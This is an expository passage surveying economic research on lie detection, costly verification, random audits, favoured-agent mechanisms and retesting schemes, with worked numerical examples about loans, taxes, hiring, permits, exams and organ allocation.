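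Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies a speaker and a listener who partly agree, as when a worker wants a slightly harder job than suits him but not one far beyond his ability. He finds that the listener can learn the whole truth even if she detects fewer than half of all lies, but that better detection doesn't always help her. If the speaker has to make precise claims, full honesty is possible when detection is certain and at some intermediate detection rates, but not at rates just below certainty. If the speaker can also make vague claims, such as "my ability is at least 0.5", full honesty is possible at every high enough rate.

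Min and Ederer consider the opposite case, in which the speaker can commit to how often he will lie. Suppose a company's product is good with probability 0.3, and a customer buys if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. The company always calls a good product good. Without lie detection, it can also call a bad product good three times in seven, and the customer will still buy.

If the customer detects 40% of lies, the company lies about 71% of bad products instead of 43%. She still misses lies about 43% of bad products, so she buys as often as before and is no better off. Once she detects more than 57% of lies, the company can no longer make up for detection by lying more, and she starts to benefit.

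## When verification costs money or is scarce

Ball and Kattwinkel's tests are free, so the principal can test everybody. In older work, each inspection costs money but reveals the agent's type for certain. The principal saves money by inspecting only some agents, and a liar goes undetected if she doesn't inspect him.

### From debt to random audits

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, used this idea to explain why many loans are simple debts. Suppose a lender has to pay for an inspection to see a firm's profit. The firm will always choose the uninspected report with the smallest repayment, so all uninspected reports must carry the same repayment, as in an ordinary loan. If the firm earns too little to cover it, it has to say so, and the lender inspects and takes what there is, which corresponds to bankruptcy.

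The argument assumes that the lender inspects a given report either always or never, but she can save money by inspecting at random. Suppose the firm earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one. It repays 60 in a good year and hands over all 40 in a bad one. If it reports a bad year when it had a good one, it keeps 60 if the lender doesn't inspect and loses everything if she does. Telling the truth would leave it 40, so the lender needs to inspect only one in three reports of a bad year.

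Kim Border and Joel Sobel developed the theory of random audits in 1987, for a principal who collects money from people whose wealth she can't see. She audits low reports more often than high ones and gives a rebate to people whose reports prove true.

Rebates for honest households can reduce the number of audits a government needs. Suppose it wants 40 from each rich household, which has 100, and an average of 10 from each poor one, which has 30. It takes everything from a rich household that it catches posing as poor. If honest poor households pay 10 whether or not they are audited, the government has to audit a third of those who say they are poor. It can audit only a quarter if it instead charges them 20 when it doesn't audit them and pays them 20 when it audits them and finds them honest. An honest poor household still pays 10 on average, but a rich one that lies pays an average of 0.75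 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40, the same as if it told the truth.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1989 that rewarding honesty also makes sense when people dislike risk. A small reward adds very little risk for honest people, and liars never receive it.

### What it costs to deter a lie

Suppose the agent gains b from an undetected lie. An inspection costs c and catches a liar with probability d, and honest agents always pass. A caught liar loses L, the most the principal can take from him, including what he gained by lying.

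If she inspects a share q of claims, a liar gains b − qdL on average. He tells the truth if

q ≥ b/(dL),

so the cheapest deterrent costs her cb/(dL) per claim. It is worth buying if being able to trust the claim is worth more than that to her. If dL is less than b, no inspection rate is high enough, because q can't exceed 1.

For example, let b = 50, c = 10, d = 0.5 and L = 200. The principal has to inspect half of all claims, which costs 5 per claim. If L were only 80, a liar would expect to lose just 40 even if she inspected every claim, so he would lie.

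Suppose she can also buy a better inspection that costs 20 and catches 80% of liars. When L = 200, she needs to use it on only 31% of claims, but this costs an average of 6.25 per claim, more than the cruder inspection. When L = 80, only the better inspection works, and she has to use it on 78% of claims, at an average cost of about 15.6 per claim. When both inspections work, she should choose the one with the lower c/d.

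Wrongly failing honest claimants adds another cost. Suppose the cruder inspection also fails one in ten of the honest claimants it checks, and each of them loses 200. If the principal inspects half of all claims, honest claimants lose 10 each on average, twice what she spends on inspection per claim. She could compensate them by paying more for every claim, but that would also make lying more attractive, so she would have to inspect more often. She would need to add 12.5 to each payment and inspect 62.5% of claims.

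### The favoured agent

Ben-Porath and colleagues (2014) study a principal who has one good to give away and can't use payments. Every agent wants the good, and an agent's type θ is what the principal gains by giving it to him. She can learn an agent's type for certain at cost c, and can punish him only by withholding the good.

Let p(θ) be the chance that type θ gets the good, and a(θ) the chance that he gets it after an inspection. A liar who claims to be θ gets the good only if the principal doesn't inspect him, which happens with probability p(θ) − a(θ). This is the same for every liar, whatever his true type. The type with the lowest chance of getting the good honestly therefore has the most to gain from lying, and if he tells the truth, so will everyone else. If his chance is φ, the principal has to set

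a(θ) = p(θ) − φ.

If she raises φ, she gives the good to low types more often but can inspect every other type less often. On average, each agent contributes p(θ)(θ − c) + φc to her payoff.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the principal does best by using a favoured-agent mechanism, or by choosing at random among several equally good ones. She picks one agent to favour and sets a threshold. Each agent's net value is the value he reports minus the cost of inspecting him. If no other agent's net value exceeds the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good without an inspection. Otherwise, she inspects whoever has the highest net value and gives him the good if he told the truth.

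To find the threshold, suppose the best of the other agents has a net value of v. If the principal gives the good to the favoured agent without inspecting him, she expects his average value, E[θ]. If she instead inspects whichever of the two has the higher net value, she expects E[max(θ − c, v)]. The threshold is the v at which these are equal. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is √(2c) − c when c is at most 1/2.

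With two such agents and c = 0.08, the threshold is 0.32, so the other agent has to report at least 0.4.

| Rule | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Inspect nobody | 0.500 |
| Always inspect the higher report | 0.587 |
| Favour one agent unless the other reports at least 0.08 | 0.593 |
| Favour one agent unless the other reports at least 0.4 | 0.608 |
| Know both values for free | 0.667 |

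The favoured agent can't gain by lying, even if he knows the other agent's report. If that report is below 0.4, he gets the good whatever he says. If it is higher, he can win only by passing an inspection.

Each agent has a threshold calculated from his distribution of values and his inspection cost, and the principal should favour the agent with the highest threshold. She is more likely to favour an agent if his value tends to be high, if it is less uncertain, or if he is expensive to inspect. Agents may therefore try to make themselves more expensive to inspect. In the example, the agent who isn't favoured gets the good with probability 0.42. If he could raise his inspection cost from 0.08 to 0.125, he would become the favoured agent and get it with probability 0.58.

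The principal also has to keep paying for inspections that only confirm what agents told her, because they would start lying if she stopped. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, note that the results showing that the principal can do without commitment in evidence models don't apply when verification is costly.

In their own model, a principal decides whether to adopt a policy after hearing from several agents. Each agent can either cast a vote, which she gives a standard weight, or make a specific claim, which counts for more. She inspects a claim only if it would change the decision. They suggest that the European Commission could review mergers similarly, assuming a standard efficiency gain unless the companies claim a larger one and checking only claims that would affect the outcome.

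### When a liar keeps part of the prize

An employer may learn the truth about a new worker for free, but only after hiring him. If she then dismisses him, he keeps the salary he has already earned. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models this by assuming that the principal can take back only a share s of the prize.

If the employer hires whoever reports the highest ability, weak applicants have almost no chance of getting the job by being honest, so they will claim the highest possible ability and accept the risk of dismissal. Better applicants then have to exaggerate too, and the employer ends up hiring at random. To prevent this, she has to give the weakest applicant at least 1 − s times the best applicant's chance of getting the job.

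Suppose there are two applicants with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and s = 1/2. The employer should shortlist anyone who reports an ability above 0.586, and shortlist anyone who reports less with probability 0.29. She then picks someone at random from the shortlist, or from both applicants if it is empty. Strong applicants get the job with probability 0.71 and weak ones with probability 0.35. Lying doubles a weak applicant's chance of getting the job, but he keeps only half the prize, so he gains nothing.

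The average ability of the person hired is 0.586, compared with 0.5 if she chose at random. More applicants wouldn't raise this average, because she would still have to give weak applicants half the chance of being hired that strong ones get. If she could take back 90% of the prize, the highest possible average would be 0.76, and she would need six applicants to reach it.

When there are too few applicants to reach the limit, the employer does best to restrict claims to a range and hire whoever makes the highest claim, breaking ties at random. When there are more than enough, shortlisting is best. She can get the same result by discarding some applications at random before comparing the rest. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk liken this to stories of personnel departments that discard every fifth application.

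### More prizes than checks

Sometimes the principal can make only a fixed number of checks, such as when few experts are available to review applications. In *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2024) consider a government that has m work permits to give out but can check only k applicants. Checks are free and perfect, but k is less than m, so the government can't check everyone who gets a permit.

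In their example, there are three applicants, two permits and one check, and values are uniform between 0 and 1. From their solution, the best rule works as follows:

- An applicant who reports more than about 0.45 gets a permit if his report is one of the two highest.
- An applicant who reports between about 0.35 and 0.45 gets one on merit only if his report is the highest.
- The government checks one of the applicants who won on merit, and gives out any remaining permits by lottery.

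The lottery gives even the lowest types about a 35% chance of a permit, which is enough to make them report truthfully. The permits create a total value of 1.223 on average, compared with 1 if both were given out at random and 1.25 if they always went to the best two applicants. A simpler rule, which checks the highest report and gives the second permit to one of the other two applicants at random, would create 1.125.

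The government has to keep the reports secret. If an applicant with a low value knew that the other two had reported high values, he would have no chance of a permit by being honest, so he would lie and hope to avoid the check. The favoured-agent mechanism doesn't need this secrecy.

Erlanson and Kleiner leave open how many checks a principal should buy. In their example, the first check adds 0.223 to the value of the permits. A second would add only 0.027, bringing the value to the full 1.25 because the government could then check both winners. If each check cost 0.05, the government should buy one.

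### Retesting as few students as possible

Meir and colleagues ask how few students the teacher in the home exam has to retest. They require that an honest student never gets less than he deserves and that no mark falls below −ξ.

If retests are perfect, the teacher can give every student at least some minimum mark γ without a retest. A student who reports t above γ gets t if he is honest, and faces a retest with probability

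(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

If the retest shows that a student lied, he gets −ξ. A student who deserves no more than γ gains t − γ if he gets away with claiming t. If the teacher catches him, his payoff is −ξ instead of t, a loss of t + ξ. The retest probability is therefore the earlier formula b/(dL) with b = t − γ, L = t + ξ and d = 1.

For marks spread evenly between 0 and 1, the trade-off looks like this:

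| Minimum mark γ | Average excess mark | Students retested if liars get 0 | Students retested if liars get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 34% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme that meets their requirements can be more accurate with fewer retests. The teacher doesn't need to know the distribution of marks to keep students honest, though knowing it helps her choose γ. For the 2022 distribution of SAT scores, she could keep the average excess below 5% of the full mark by retesting 20% of students, without giving anyone a negative mark.

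When retests are noisy, Meir and colleagues require only that an honest student gets, on average, at least what he deserves. They extend the scoring rule described earlier to a family of schemes in which the teacher can retest fewer students if she makes the marks more extreme.

In one of these schemes, the teacher retests a third of students when marks are spread evenly, and the average excess is 0.048. Perfect retests would achieve almost the same with γ = 0.3 and no negative marks. With noisy retests, marks can fall to −3.85. Even an honest student who deserves full marks gets −0.85 if the teacher retests him and he answers everything correctly, and 3.15 if she doesn't retest him. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if the teacher can't give negative marks, no scheme with noisy retests does better than choosing at random between retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

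### When to ask again

When an agent's type changes over time, the principal also has to decide when to ask for new evidence. In the United States, the priority of most patients waiting for a liver depends on laboratory tests that show how ill they are. Transplant centres must update the results every seven days for the sickest patients, but only once a year for the least ill. Centres can update them sooner, and they tend to immediately report changes that raise a patient's priority and delay reporting those that lower it.

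Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, model testing over two periods, with a decision at the end of the second. A test reveals the patient's current condition but is costly for both sides. The patient sometimes learns his condition without a test, and he can hide results but can't fake them.

If the patient had no reason to hide anything, and testing costs were moderate, the principal would ask for a test in the second period only if she had no result from the first. But under that policy, the patient may test himself early and report the result only if it helps him.

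For a range of moderate costs, the principal does best to ask for another test after a favourable result or no result, but not after an unfavourable one. Testing early no longer helps the patient, because he has to take another test even after a favourable result. He also has no reason to hide an unfavourable result, since another test would probably cost him more than it was worth. If testing is more expensive for the principal and the patient has little reason to test early, she should instead treat a favourable first result as final.

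### How much to spend on accuracy

Ball and Kattwinkel's table of pass probabilities can represent random inspections. If the principal inspects a share q(θ') of those who report θ', and inspections are perfect, every liar who reports θ' passes with probability 1 − q(θ'). This probability doesn't depend on the liar's true type, so the table always meets the product condition.

With an imperfect test, by contrast, a liar's chance of escaping detection can depend on his true type. A principal who inspects at random can also lower that chance by paying for more inspections, whereas in Ball and Kattwinkel's framework she can only choose among the tests she has.

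The framework doesn't determine how much the seller should invest in a more accurate test. In the pricing example, a test with precision λ = 1 is worth at most 0.022 per buyer to her. To find the best precision, she would also need to know how the test's cost rises with λ, which the model doesn't include.

If tests cost money, the principal may no longer be able to choose one before she knows her goal. An inspection that catches 80% of liars is more discerning than one that catches 50%, provided that honest agents always pass both, so she could always use the better one if both were free. If the better inspection costs 20 and the worse one costs 10, she should choose the worse one when a liar can lose 200 and the better one when he can lose only 80.
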